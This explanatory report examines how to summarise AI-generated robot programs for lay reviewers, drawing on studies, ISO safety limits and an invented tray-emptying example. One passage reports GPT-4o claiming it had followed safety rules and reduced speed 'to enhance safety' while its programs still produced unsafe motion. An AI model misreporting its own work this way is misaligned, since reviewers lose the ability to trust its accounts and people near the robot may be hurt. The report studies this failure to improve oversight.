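# Plain-language summaries of AI-written robot programs for non-programmer reviewers

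## Generated robot programs and the people who approve them

A large language model can turn a person's plain-language description of a job into code that a robot arm, a delivery robot or a humanoid carries out. Before the program runs, someone at the site has to decide whether to allow it, and that person often cannot read code. This lay reviewer works from a summary, which may be prose, numbered steps, a flowchart or blocks, so the reliability of the approval depends on how accurately the summary describes the program.

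### From request to program

Engineers give the model a library of ready-made commands, and it writes a program that calls them instead of driving the motors directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the commands into perception (find the pot in the camera image), planning (choose a grasp) and control (move to a position, close the gripper). Each command relies on a good deal of conventional robot software.

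*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) presents CodeBotler, a tool for mobile service robots that shows the procedure in its simplest form. CodeBotler has eight commands, including `go_to`, `ask`, `say`, `pick` and `place`. When a request arrives, the tool sends the model a list of these commands, a few example programs and the request. The model replies with a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. When the interpreter reaches `go_to("lobby")`, it passes "lobby" to the robot's navigation software, which drives the robot there.

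Around 2022, systems mostly had the model pick one skill at a time from a menu. A whole program can also include loops, quantities and geometry. Li and colleagues report that on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the early Code as Policies system succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that worked in plain sentences. People can also store a program, inspect it, change one number and run it again, so they can approve it in advance.

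By late 2026, such programs work well on real hardware. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the ACE-CaP Team had a coding agent write, test and revise a program for each of eight manipulation tasks. The team then froze the programs and ran each one 30 times, and 221 of the 240 trials succeeded. No person or agent chose actions during the runs. Someone can still press a stop button, but people have to do most of their judging of a frozen program before it starts.

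*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks and found that success rose as the commands became more high-level, which gives designers a reason to use such commands. A high-level command is easy to name in a summary, but it hides more detail. For example, in *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a planning interface for a two-armed robot, the single command `pick_and_place` expands into nine smaller actions.

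### Who approves

Programming an industrial robot has long been specialist work. The robots often use their makers' own languages, such as ABB's RAPID, and *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) describes these as stricter than Python in syntax and execution. A line operator who once learned some Python might still be unable to follow a program written in one of them. ABB says a shortage of specialist programming skills is one reason for the demand for AI in robotics.

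Language models move robot programming towards people who know the job but not the robot. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) lists lab technicians and healthcare professionals among the intended users. *Robo-Blocks* (2026), which concerns people with no programming or robotics expertise, mentions robots in hotels, hospitals and homes. Such people would include a nurse who wants a delivery robot to behave differently at night, or a caregiver setting up a companion robot. Standard Bots sells a chat interface that frontline factory workers use to set up robot tasks on an iPad (Koetsier, 2026, *You Can Now Vibe Code A Robot*).

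Non-programmers tend to leave the code alone when they have the choice. In *Alchemist*, Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a chat-based robot programming system to five researchers from biology, chemistry and biophysics and to five roboticists. Four of the roboticists opened the code editor, but only one of the life scientists did. The others asked the model again when something went wrong, and one explained, "I lack the confidence to examine the code". The sample of ten people is tiny, though the direction of the difference is not surprising.

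In that study, the person who made the request also decided whether to run the generated program. In a hospital or factory, these may be different people, and the reviewer may never see the exact wording of the request.

### The tray program

The following program is invented. An operator asks a robot arm to empty a tray of parts into a bin, and the model returns this:

```
set_speed(0.8)
while parts_on_tray():
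    p = next_part()
    move_to(above(p, 0.10))
    move_to(p)
    close_gripper(force=60)
    move_to(BIN, speed=1.2)
    open_gripper()
```

Speeds are in metres per second, heights in metres and force in newtons. The first line sets a speed of 0.8 m/s for every move without its own speed. The line beginning with `while` repeats the indented lines as long as parts remain on the tray. On each pass, the program gets the position of a part. The gripper then moves to a point 10 cm above the part, descends, closes with a force of 60 N, travels to the bin and opens.

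Two relevant facts are missing from these lines. The site limits robot speed to 1.0 m/s, and `next_part()` returns the same part again if the grip failed.

The operator receives this summary:

> The robot picks up each part and puts it in the bin until the tray is empty. It moves at 0.8 m/s.

On a good day the tray empties much as described. The summary nevertheless has three defects.

**The summary gives the wrong speed for the move that breaks the site's limit.** Its figure of 0.8 m/s comes from the code and is correct for two of the three moves in each pass, but the robot moves to the bin, with a part in its gripper, at 1.2 m/s. An operator who compares 0.8 with the site's limit of 1.0 m/s will find nothing wrong, even though the program breaks the limit on every trip to the bin. A limit of this size is realistic, since the checking software that Kim and colleagues built issues a warning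 above a recommended 1 m/s.

**The program may never stop.** Suppose one part is greasy and slips out of the gripper each time. The arm travels to the bin empty, opens the gripper and comes back. The tray still holds a part, so the loop runs again, and `next_part()` returns the same greasy part. The code has no limit on attempts and no way to skip to another part. This is an edge case, an unusual situation that a program may or may not handle. Here the loop keeps running because the tray never empties, although "until the tray is empty" implies that it will.

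**The program doesn't check that the grip held.** It goes straight from closing the gripper to carrying the part. If the part falls on the way to the bin, the tray still ends up empty, so this time the loop ends and the program finishes normally, leaving the part on the floor.

All three are problems in the program as well as in the summary. A better summary would let the operator see them and send the program back, but it would not fix them.

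### Four things that can disagree

The tray example contains a request, some code, a summary and a robot's motion. Any two of these can differ, and for different reasons.

The code can depart from the request because people leave so much out of requests. Schroder and colleagues give the example "move the object left", which doesn't specify the distance, whose left, or which object. Berenz, Kim and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* that people also rarely specify how close a robot should come or where it should look. The model has to fill these gaps, and can do so in a way the person did not want. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of one coding agent's failed runs. In about a quarter of them, the instruction either omitted the test of success or contradicted it. Sometimes the software changes the request on its way to the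 model. Alchemist, for example, added to every user message an instruction to return the arm to its home position.

The robot's motion can differ from what a reader of the code would expect, because the code does not fully describe the world the robot works in. The same program can produce very different sequences of actions from different starting situations, so Hu and colleagues tested programs from several. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026) found that, in simulations of ABB robots, programs that looked plausible as text could still fail, for instance because the arm could not reach a target. Karli and colleagues traced the main failures in their study to the vision and motion-planning software, not the generated code. One of their biochemistry users complained that the robot "keeps knocking over things".

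Simulation alone does not close this gap. In one experiment for *ACE-CaP-0*, an agent refined a program for plugging in a charger over ten rounds of simulation, but the program failed every trial on the real robot because it could not grasp the plug. The team thinks this was probably because the simulated camera didn't have the blind regions that the real camera has at close range.

A divergence is any difference between what the summary leads the reviewer to expect and what the code does, so a summary can diverge from the code without containing a false statement. For example, a reader of the tray summary will probably expect the arm to notice a dropped part, although the summary doesn't say it will.

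A description can also contradict the robot's motion. Kim and colleagues included safety rules in GPT-4o's instructions and asked it to review its own programs. It often reported that it had followed the rules, in one case that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety", but the resulting motion was still unsafe. The researchers discovered this from the execution trace, which records the robot's positions and their times during a real or simulated run.

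The request and the summary are the only pair that a lay reviewer can compare unaided. Participants in the study by Schroder and colleagues did this, reading the displayed steps to see where the robot's plan differed from what they had asked for. But the reviewer wants to know whether the robot will safely do what the request calls for, and the comparison answers that only if the summary matches the code and the code produces the expected motion. The tray operator would find that the two texts agree but would learn nothing about the 1.2.

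### Accurate and complete

A summary is accurate if nothing in it contradicts the code, and complete if it includes everything the reviewer needs to judge the program's safety and purpose.

The tray summary is both inaccurate and incomplete. Its statement "It moves at 0.8 m/s" contradicts the line that sends the arm to the bin, and it omits the endless loop and the missing grip check. Its first sentence fairly describes a run in which every grip holds, but the operator also needed to know what happens when a grip fails.

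Accuracy alone is a weak standard, because a writer can meet it by saying less. Without its second sentence, the tray summary would be accurate but would tell the operator nothing about speed. Completeness is harder to define, since it depends on the reviewer and the site. The 1.2 m/s speed matters so much here because of a limit that appears nowhere in the program. A complete summary can still leave out details the operator doesn't need, such as the fact that the program stores a part's position under the name `p`.

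Accuracy and completeness measure how well the summary matches the code, not the robot's actual motion. Even with an accurate and complete summary, worn gripper pads could still drop a part, but the operator would know from reading it that the program doesn't check for dropped parts.

Berenz and colleagues studied robot programs with two layers, a short script meant to be readable and a layer of Python beneath it. Their instructions to a coding agent required the script to show the safety constraints and describe the behaviour fully, so that nobody needed to read the Python. They then counted the conditions, priorities and other pieces of logic in each layer for two behaviours of a Pepper humanoid robot. With these rules, the script contained 76 pieces of logic and the Python 19. Without them, the script contained 40 and the Python 41, so a person who read only the script would have missed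 about half of the logic. The programs worked both with and without the rules, so a successful run would not have revealed how much the script left out. The study covered only two behaviours, and the script is code rather than a prose summary.

### What current systems show their users

Alchemist (2024) hid the code editor by default to avoid overwhelming users. The chat window showed only the model's explanation of the program it had written, so users who kept the default view had to rely on that explanation and a 3D view of the robot.

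Some products are still meant for people who will look at code. *ABB Brings AI Assistance to RobotStudio Simulation Software* (Dietrich, 2025) reports that the assistant ABB added to its RobotStudio software in 2025 offers coding suggestions and help with syntax. ABB aims it at both new programmers and experienced engineers.

Research systems from 2026 show users more. RoboCritics displays the code, a replayable simulation, and plain-language warnings when the recorded motion is too fast or comes too close to an object. SHRIMP shows no code. It presents a plan from the model GPT-5.1 as a row of steps, which users can open to see the smaller actions inside and their parameters (settings such as a position or a waiting time). Users can also step through the plan in a physics simulation.

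Schroder and colleagues tested how much of this display people need. Each of 35 participants used three versions, all with the simulation: the full display, one that showed only the high-level steps with the arm and object for each, and one with no visible plan. Participants rated the full version as more transparent than the one with no plan (4.77 against 4.34 on average). Ratings for the version with only high-level steps did not differ significantly from either. Task success also did not differ significantly between the versions. The ratings measured how transparent the system felt, and the study did not test whether participants would catch planted errors.

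A list of high-level steps for the tray program would read roughly "pick up part, place in bin, repeat", which omits all three facts the operator needed. Opening the steps in SHRIMP would not have shown the speed either, because its commands take settings such as arm, object, position and waiting time, but not speed or gripping force.

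## What a summary must tell the reviewer

A summary that covered every line of a program would be about as hard to read as the code, so its writer has to choose what to include. The errors that language models make are a good guide, because a lay reviewer can reject a bad program only if the summary includes the bad part. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from robot arms, though the clearest safety failures come from home automation.

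### Actions that nobody asked for

In *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, Andrao, Morra and Schiavo (2026) showed 14 people with intellectual disabilities eight videos of home automation and asked for instructions that would produce each scene. They collected 127 instructions and kept the 56 that had the form of a rule. ChatGPT-4o received each rule with a list of the home's devices and a basic floor plan, and wrote pseudo-code, an informal outline of a program. Two researchers judged 37 of the programs correct and found errors in the other 19. Six programs had direct safety implications.

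In five of those six, the program responded to a fire by opening all the doors and windows and turning on the ceiling lights, although open doors and windows can help fire and smoke spread. One participant's rule was "You have to warn if the house is on fire". The program sent a warning, then called a function named `activateEmergencyDevices`, which unlocked doors, opened windows, switched on lamps and turned off heaters.

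A summary based on the function names would read "If there is a fire, the system warns you and activates the emergency devices", and most people would approve it. They would need to know what the program does with the windows before they could object. The summary therefore has to list the program's physical actions, including those inside functions with reassuring names.

The summary must also say what triggers the actions. Another participant wrote the rule "At night, a fire is lit in the fireplace" for a video in which a fireplace comes on when it is cold and dark, and the model wrote an evacuation procedure. Anyone who knew the request would notice the mistake as soon as they read the program's trigger.

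Andrao and colleagues attribute the failures partly to vague requests, which left the model to fill in missing details. They recommend plain-language summaries or visual simulations for users who cannot read code. The study was small and used one older model, and the programs controlled household devices, not robots. Newer models may avoid mistakes like opening windows during a fire, but people also leave out details when they make requests to robots.

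Early robot programs also contained extra steps. Chen and Huang (2024), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, gave three models ten attempts each at programming a robot arm to pour the contents of a graduated cylinder into a beaker and put the cylinder back. All 30 attempts failed. After pouring, one program sent the arm back to the beaker and opened the gripper there, before the cylinder had been put back. An unneeded `open_gripper()` is valid Python, so it produces no error message and the mistake shows only when the robot runs. An ordered list of the program's actions would have revealed it beforehand.

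The models were GPT-3.5, Bard and LLaMA-2, all long obsolete. Even so, they completed 40% to 70% of trials once the researchers repeated the key constraints in the request and gave them a function for looking up exact measurements.

### Wrong numbers

Chen and Huang needed that function because the models had been making up measurements. The prompt gave the objects' measurements, but some programs used different numbers. Telling the models to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not solve the problem.

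Models can also change numbers while editing a program that already works. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,720 short movement routines from a company that builds production systems. The model had ten attempts at each of three edits: changing one setting, adding an offset move, and reversing the route. A rule-based validator checked the results, including the velocity, zone, tool and position in each instruction. (The zone is how far from a target the arm may begin to round the corner towards the next one.)

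With English prompts, when the model changed a setting, at least one of its ten attempts was correct for 99% of routines, but all ten were correct for only 74%. The figures were 92% and 40% when it added an offset, and 84% and 53% when it reversed the route. Someone who receives a single program should expect a success rate between the two figures for that type of change.

The summary of an edited program should list every change, requested or not, because a reviewer who asked for a different tool would have no reason to look for a new speed. All ten attempts to change a setting failed on only a few routines, which tended to have long position names. In those cases the model also changed other settings, often the velocity. When adding an offset, it sometimes altered the original instruction or inserted extra ones.

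A number that is right for one object can also be wrong for another. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, a simulated arm with a suction cup moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. The program was valid and the arm could reach its targets, but the program reused a release height meant for boxes 100 mm tall on boxes 200 mm tall. At release, the tip of the tool was 60 mm below the top of the box, and the cup failed to let go.

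Summaries should state what the program assumes about objects, because lay reviewers are often the people best placed to check those assumptions. For example, a reviewer can check the statement "The release height is set for boxes 10 cm tall" because anyone on the site can see how tall the boxes are. A summary that said only "The robot places each box on the pallet" would leave out the assumption the reviewer needs to check.

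The same simulations produced failures that no reader could have predicted from a summary. When asked to stack 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid, the system wrote two programs with targets beyond the arm's reach. Its third program placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. A summary can state whether anyone has simulated the whole job, and with which objects. The simulations covered one robot cell and a handful of tasks, so they show that such failures happen but give little idea of how often.

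### Units, defaults and values stored elsewhere

A summary must state each parameter's unit, and that unit must match the one used for the limit the parameter is compared with. The tray program uses metres per second, while robot standards usually use millimetres per second, so a reviewer could compare 1.2 with 250. It also helps to give a familiar comparison, such as that 1.2 m/s is roughly walking pace.

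The reviewer also needs to know when a value applies. The tray program's speed of 0.8 m/s is only a default, and the line for the bin overrides it. It is safest to report the highest speed the robot will reach, then the moves that reach it, because an average or "normal" speed hides the override.

If a command omits a value, the robot still uses one. For example, if a program calls `close_gripper()` without specifying a force, the command library supplies the force, so it can't be included in a summary written from the program alone.

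In industrial code, most values may be elsewhere. This is a typical instruction from the RAPID study:

```
MoveJ pR7_400, vR7_rapid, z50, toR7_active\WObj:=woR7_Base;
```

The names stand for the target position, the speed, the tool and the coordinate frame for the position. Only the zone, `z50`, includes a readable number. If someone raised the value of `vR7_rapid` in another file, every routine that uses it would run faster, with no change to the routine's text. The summary "Moves at rapid speed" is accurate but useless to a reviewer because it doesn't say how fast the robot moves.

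Other settings belong to the robot as a whole. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on setting the tool centre point (the point on the tool that the program steers) and the payload. If the tool centre point is wrong by 5 cm, a correct program will send the tool to the wrong place. The summary should give the value in use and where it came from: the request, the program, a default or a setting outside the program.

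### When a number is dangerous

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 includes the task program in the robot application, along with the robot, its tool and the workpieces (ISO, 2025). A new program therefore changes part of what the site's risk assessment covered.

The most useful speed to know is 250 mm/s, or 0.25 m/s. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) gives it as the maximum "reduced speed" in the new edition. This limit applies to the manual mode people use to teach a robot its positions, not to automatic running, where the acceptable speed depends on the fence, the sensors and who can get near the arm. The tray program's 0.8 m/s is more than three times reduced speed, which could be fine behind a fence but dangerous beside an open workbench.

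The edition also introduces Class I robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes them as arms with at most 10 kg of moving mass, a top speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N. The arm must be physically unable to exceed these figures; a software limit does not count. According to the pain research behind the standard, 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area studied. The test assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm², so the highest pressure is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 N/cm². A sharp edge would concentrate the same force on a smaller area, so the pressure also depends on the shape of the tool.

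For stronger robots that may touch people, the limit depends on which part of the body is touched. Hartmann and colleagues report force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and distinguish clamping, where the person cannot pull away, from a passing knock. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives an example with limits of 250 N for the back of the hand and 150 N for the arm. Each figure applies only to a particular measuring device. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the established limits are based on a limited set of experiments and may change.

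A rough calculation shows how speed affects force. If the trapped hand acts as a spring of stiffness *k* and absorbs all the kinetic energy of a robot and part with moving mass *m* and speed *v*, the peak force is *F* = *v*√(*mk*). With 5 kg of moving mass and the 75 N/mm stiffness of IFA's measuring device for the hand, the force is about 150 N at 0.25 m/s and about 735 N at 1.2 m/s, nearly three times IFA's 250 N figure. The calculation ignores the motors, any padding and any automatic stop, so real installations need measurements.

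A lay reviewer should not have to work out an acceptable speed. IFA tells the integrator, the company that installs the robot, to measure the contact forces, lower the speed until they are acceptable, record that speed and inform the operators. A site where people share space with a robot should therefore already have a recorded speed, and the summary can show the program's speed next to it. The reviewer also needs to know whether the controller enforces the recorded speed as a limit, whatever the program contains. IFA warns that many installations needlessly exceed the contact limits because their safety parameters are set wrongly.

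ISO 10218-2 covers laboratory automation but excludes healthcare, household products and places open to the public. A lab technician can therefore use the standard's limits, but a nurse or caregiver needs limits from the robot's maker or from whoever is responsible for safety on the ward or in the home.

### Loops and waits

In the study by Andrao and colleagues, the model turned the rule "When someone is in the bathroom, you should wait until it's free" into an unsafe program that locked the bathroom door until a sensor detected movement inside. Someone who had fainted would stay locked in.

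For every loop, the summary should give the stopping condition, the maximum number of repeats, and what happens if the condition is never met. Waiting for a sensor counts as a loop, but with a maximum time instead of a maximum number of repeats. Phrases such as "until the tray is empty" and "until there is movement" sound like a guarantee that the condition will be met. The third fact matters most because it makes the writer consider the case where it isn't.

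If the program has no limit on retries, the summary has to include that too. "It keeps trying until someone presses stop" is easy to understand, and the reviewer can then ask whether anyone will be there to press it.

### Failures the program does not handle

Even a careful line-by-line summary of the code will not mention that a check is missing, because no line shows it. The writer, whether a person or a model, has to start with a list of things that can go wrong in this kind of job and see whether the program checks for each one.

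For a pick-and-place program, a starting list of events to cover would include a missing part, a failed grip, a dropped part, a full or blocked destination, a position the arm cannot reach, a sensor that gives no reading, a person reaching in, and a restart after someone stops the program halfway. The summary should give the robot's response to each event or state that the program has none. The writer also needs the documentation for the robot's commands, because `close_gripper` might stop the program after an empty grip on one robot and simply close the gripper on another.

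A summary also needs some detail about how the program handles failures, because a response such as "the robot returns to its home position" is itself a movement and may not be safe. In the RobotStudio pyramid task, the stored home position left the wrist joint at an angle of about 112 degrees, and the joint went out of range on a later move. The successful program first sent the arm through a different pose.

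### The checklist

A summary of a generated robot program should answer these questions:

1. What starts the program, what does the robot physically do, in order, and where does it finish?
2. Which actions or values were not in the request? If this is an edited program, what changed?
3. What are the highest speed and force, and which heights and waiting times matter? In what units, during which actions, and where does each value come from?
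4. What is the site's limit for each of these values, and does the controller enforce it?
5. What does the program assume about the size, position and weight of objects, and about the tool?
6. For each loop or wait, what ends it, what is the maximum, and what happens if the end never comes?
7. Which failures does the program handle, and what does the robot do in each case?
8. Which likely failures does it not handle?
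9. Has anyone simulated or run the whole program, and with which objects?

"Unknown" is an acceptable answer and often an important one. If nobody can find the numeric value of `vR7_rapid`, the reviewer should know that before approving the program.

### A fuller summary of the tray program

Some of the answers for the tray program, such as the site's speed limit and the behaviour of `next_part()` after a failed grip, come from outside its code. Suppose also that the controller does not enforce the site's limit and that nobody has simulated the program. The operator could then receive this:

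> The robot empties the tray into the bin, one part at a time. It carries each part to the bin at 1.2 m/s, which is over the site limit of 1.0 m/s, and the controller does not enforce that limit. It works until the tray is empty, with no limit on attempts, so if a part keeps slipping, the robot tries it again until someone presses stop. It does not check that the gripper is holding anything, so if a part falls on the way, the robot carries on and finishes normally. After gripping a part, it heads for the bin without first rising clear of the tray. For each part, the gripper moves to 10 cm above it, comes down, closes with a force of 60 N, goes to the bin and opens. All moves except the one to the bin run at 0.8 m/s. The robot finishes at the bin with its gripper open. The program does not check whether the bin is full or in place, or whether anyone is within reach. The request gave no speeds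 or force, so those values came from the language model. The bin's position comes from the robot's settings. Nobody has simulated or run this program.

The fourth warning is new. It came from writing the actions out in order, which showed that the robot approaches each part from above but carries it away sideways. The part may hit the rim of the tray, depending on the path that `move_to` chooses, and simulation is a good way to check this.

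### Length and order

The original summary had 22 words and this one has about 210. At the same rate, a summary of a 200-line program would need more than 5,000 words, and few operators would read that before a shift. Repeated commands would shorten it, but the writer would still have to rank the details of a long program by importance.

The items in a summary are most sensibly ranked by possible harm. Values over a limit and anything that could injure someone go first, then loops that could keep running unattended, then damage to goods or equipment. Values well within their limits can go at the end or behind a button. The tray summary follows this rule, but its order depends on the parts being handled. ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. If the tray held hot bolts, the missing grip check would belong at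 the top.

Some information is the same for every program at a site, such as whether a fence or a light curtain protects people from the arm. If every summary repeats it, reviewers will learn to skip the paragraph it appears in. It would be better to put this information on a permanent sheet beside the robot and keep the summary for what is specific to the program.

A language model should not do the ranking alone. The model that wrote code to open the windows in a fire put that action in an emergency function, and it might well have listed the action as a safety feature. Fixed rules can prevent some of these mistakes by putting any number above its limit and any loop without a maximum at the top. Someone who knows the site should also decide in advance which actions always belong near the top, such as opening a door or letting go of a load.

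## Turning code into prose, steps, flowcharts or blocks

To write the fuller tray summary, someone had to read the code, look up the commands and know the site's speed limit. A site that receives new programs every week will want software to do most of this work, and there are three main ways to build it. In free explanation, a language model reads the code and describes it in its own words. In rule-based translation, ordinary software turns each piece of code into a set phrase. With a shared representation, the model fills in a structured description of the job instead of writing robot code, and fixed rules turn that description into both the reviewer's view and the executable program.

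Any of these methods can produce prose, numbered steps, a flowchart or blocks. A flowchart from a language model looks the same as one that software computed from the code, so a lay reviewer can't judge a flowchart's reliability by looking at it.

### Free explanation

Ge, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Cocobo*, built a system of this kind for the Temi service robot. The robot has five commands: wait for a wake word, go to a place, say something, ask something, and check whether a person is in front of it. A program takes shape as follows:

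1. The user describes the service in a chat, and GPT-4 replies with a list of what it takes the user to want.
2. Once the user confirms the list, GPT-4 writes the code and a text explanation.
3. GPT-4 also describes the code as a flowchart in Mermaid, a small text language for diagrams in which `A --> B` draws an arrow from A to B.
4. A script converts the Mermaid text into the longer data format that the drawing software needs.
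5. The user can edit the flowchart and press a button, and GPT-4 then writes new code to match.

Only the script in step 4 follows fixed rules. When GPT-4 turns the code into a flowchart, it can skip a command, merge two commands or describe what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. The text explanation and the flowchart can also disagree. Editing the flowchart adds another risk because GPT-4 has to infer what code the new wording calls for.

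The boxes in the flowchart describe behaviour but leave out the parameters. For example, a box could read "greet the visitor", while the sentence the robot will speak appears only in the code. This makes the chart easier to read and edit, but reviewers can't use it to check the parameters.

Ge and colleagues tested Cocobo with 16 people aged 16 to 30 who had limited programming experience. Each programmed the robot for three scenarios, with 25 minutes per task. All finished, ten within the time allowed. The system scored 72.3 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Twelve found the flowchart an intuitive way to represent the code. Three found it hard to use without basic programming knowledge, and said repeated content after an update made changes difficult to track. One participant said, "I'm not sure where it made changes".

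That complaint matters to anyone who approves edited programs. Cocobo regenerates the program, the explanation and the flowchart after each request, so the user has to compare the old and new versions from memory. Ordinary software can list every changed line of code exactly, and a system that uses free explanation should at least produce that list and have the model describe each change.

Another participant liked that the system "would add interactive details that I did not consider". The person making the request may welcome such additions, but a reviewer needs them marked as additions. Participants could try their programs on the robot whenever they wanted, and the study measured how easy Cocobo was to use but not how often the flowchart matched the code.

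A designer can reduce the model's freedom by telling it what to include. *OVITA* (2025) presents a system that adapts a robot's path to conversational requests and explains the resulting code to non-experts. The explaining model receives the code, the plan and a list of parameters the system has already extracted. The system instructs it to state the method, the values of the key parameters and the assumptions behind the changes. Supplying the parameter list makes the model less likely to omit the numbers. However, the model still selects which parameters count as "key" and can attach a correct number to the wrong action.

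Here is an invented example of a Mermaid flowchart that a model might write for the tray program:

```
flowchart TD
    A[Set the working speed] --> B{Any parts left on the tray?}
    B -- yes --> C[Pick up the next part]
    C --> D[Take it to the bin and let go]
    D --> B
    B -- no --> E[Finish]
```

On the screen, this becomes four boxes and a diamond for the question. The chart leaves out both speeds and the gripping force, and "Pick up the next part" suggests that the grip always works. But the arrow from the bin back to the question shows the loop more clearly than the original two-sentence summary did. An operator who traces the loop while thinking of a greasy part may notice that it ends only when the tray is empty.

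Another run of the same model might put 1.2 m/s in the box about the bin, or it might put 0.8 m/s, which would be wrong. The method does not determine which version the operator receives.

### Rule-based translation

The best-studied example of translation by rules comes from spreadsheets. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel add-in that sends a user's request to Codex, an early code-writing model, and runs the Python code that comes back. The add-in hides the code from the user and translates it into short English steps, which the user can edit and send back as a new request. The researchers call this grounded abstraction matching. They designed it mainly to teach people what wording the model handles well, but the steps also worked as an explanation.

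In the paper's worked example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for their average mission length. Codex writes code that includes this expression:

```
df['Space Flight (hr)'] / df['Missions'].str.count('STS')
```

The translator parses the code into a tree, with the division at the top and a branch for each side. It then works out what type of thing each part is, because the same Python symbols can mean different things. Square brackets, for example, can select a column or the first letter of a word. Each recognised operation has a phrase template, which the translator fills in as it moves through the tree. The result for this expression is `column "Space Flight (hr)" divided by count "STS" from column "Missions"`.

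The sentence is clumsy, but it exposes the mistake. "STS" appears only in the names of space shuttle missions, so the code leaves out flights on other spacecraft. A smoother explanation, such as "divides total hours by the number of missions", would have hidden the mistake, because it describes what the code was supposed to do.

Liu and colleagues gave this version to 12 people and gave another 12 a version with general advice on wording requests. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time taken, number of attempts or usability ratings. But when recovering from failures, those who saw the translated steps more often recognised a partly correct answer and built on it, moving on to a next step 19 times compared with 7 in the other group. One participant saw immediately that the code had used the "Host City" column when it should have used "Winner".

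These results apply only partly to robots. Just three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience. The participants also worked with tables of about 25 rows, so they could check the output for errors, whereas someone reviewing a robot program has to decide whether to approve it before there is any output.

The translator failed to produce steps for 13 of 159 requests because it covered only the most common parts of Python and its data library. These failures are inconvenient but visible. A system for robots could refuse to offer a program for approval until its rules cover every line, whereas a model asked to explain unfamiliar code will usually write something plausible. The steps also did not always work as commands. When given the steps, Codex wrote new code that produced the same output about 85% of the time.

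When rules generate the summary, differences between the summary and the code come from the templates. Liu and colleagues replaced the programming term "string" with "text", and had the translator add one to list positions because Python counts from zero. These adjustments help the reader, but a mistake in one would put the same error into every summary that uses it. Such errors are easier to correct than a model's, because an engineer who finds one can fix it for all future programs.

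A translator for the tray program needs a template for each command. With suitable templates, it would produce this:

1. Set the default speed to 0.8 m/s.
2. While there are parts on the tray, repeat steps 3 to 8.
3. Get the position of the next part.
4. Move to 0.10 m above the part, at the default speed.
5. Move to the part, at the default speed.
6. Close the gripper with a force of 60 N.
7. Move to the bin at 1.2 m/s.
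8. Open the gripper.

Every number in the code is now in the summary, and 1.2 m/s is next to the move it applies to. The wording of the templates matters, though. If the template for `set_speed` read "The robot moves at 0.8 m/s", the false statement from the original summary would appear in the summary of every program that sets a default speed.

The steps still don't mention the endless loop or the missing grip check, but engineers can add rules that do. One rule could print "There is no maximum number of repeats" for any loop without a counter. Another could print "The program does not check the grip" whenever the program closes the gripper and then moves the arm without testing for a part in between. Flagging loops without a counter is simple, although no rule can determine for every program whether a loop will end. Engineers can also describe the behaviour of `next_part()` in its template: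 "Get the position of the next part (the same part again if the last grip failed)". Someone has to read the command's documentation once to write that, and every later summary then includes it.

Robot programs suit this method better than spreadsheets do when they rely on a small command library. CodeBotler has eight commands, so it would need eight templates, plus a few more to cover loops, conditions and arithmetic. Programs that calculate their own paths are harder to explain this way. A rule can turn a page of trigonometry into sentences, but no operator will be able to tell from them where the arm will go, so the reviewer would need a simulation for that part.

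The other weakness is length, because a 200-line program would become roughly 200 steps. Rules can put flagged items at the top, but they work poorly for condensing thirty steps into one, such as "build the second layer of the stack".

### A shared representation

Both previous methods start from finished code. The system in *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks* (Gargioni and Fogli, 2024) avoids having ChatGPT write code for the robot, a small collaborative arm called COBOTTA. *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* (Gargioni, 2025) describes a later version with GPT-4o and a simulator. In its example, a lab technician wants the robot to shake test tubes and put them in a container.

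The technician first defines the items the job involves. For an object, they take a picture with the robot's camera and enter the gripping force and approach height. For a location, they move the arm to the spot by hand and save the position. For an action such as shaking, they guide the arm along the path to record a series of points.

The technician then types the request in the chat: "Pick the flask, shake it, and put it in the collector". The task is set to start when a person gives a signal. The technician can change the flask to a test tube without retyping the rest. The chat shows a summary, and once the technician confirms it, GPT-4o writes the task as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The designers created their own format, with a fixed set of allowed fields, because ChatGPT could not always write valid input for Blockly, Google's library for building programs out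 of interlocking blocks.

The remaining steps don't use a model. Scripts convert the JSON into Blockly's format and look up each item in a database. The technician sees blocks with labels such as "Pick", "Place" and "When-Do-Otherwise", and can rearrange or replace them. A program template then uses the data behind those blocks to produce instructions for the simulator or the real arm.

The blocks and the instructions come from the same data, so they have the same loops, conditions and order of actions, unless the scripts or the template have bugs. If the technician replaces the "collector" block with another location, the robot will go there instead. In Cocobo, the same edit would work only if GPT-4 rewrote the code correctly.

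The guarantee doesn't cover the step from the request to the JSON, where GPT-4o can misunderstand what the technician wants. To make this less likely, Gargioni limits chat requests to two levels of nesting, such as a repeated sequence inside a condition. The 2024 version allowed no nesting in the chat. Users can build deeper structures by dragging blocks, but they then need to follow the logic themselves. A misread request will show up in the blocks, so the technician has a fair chance of noticing it, though a reviewer who never saw the request has less chance. The JSON could also differ from the chat summary that the technician confirmed, so the blocks need checking rather than the summary.

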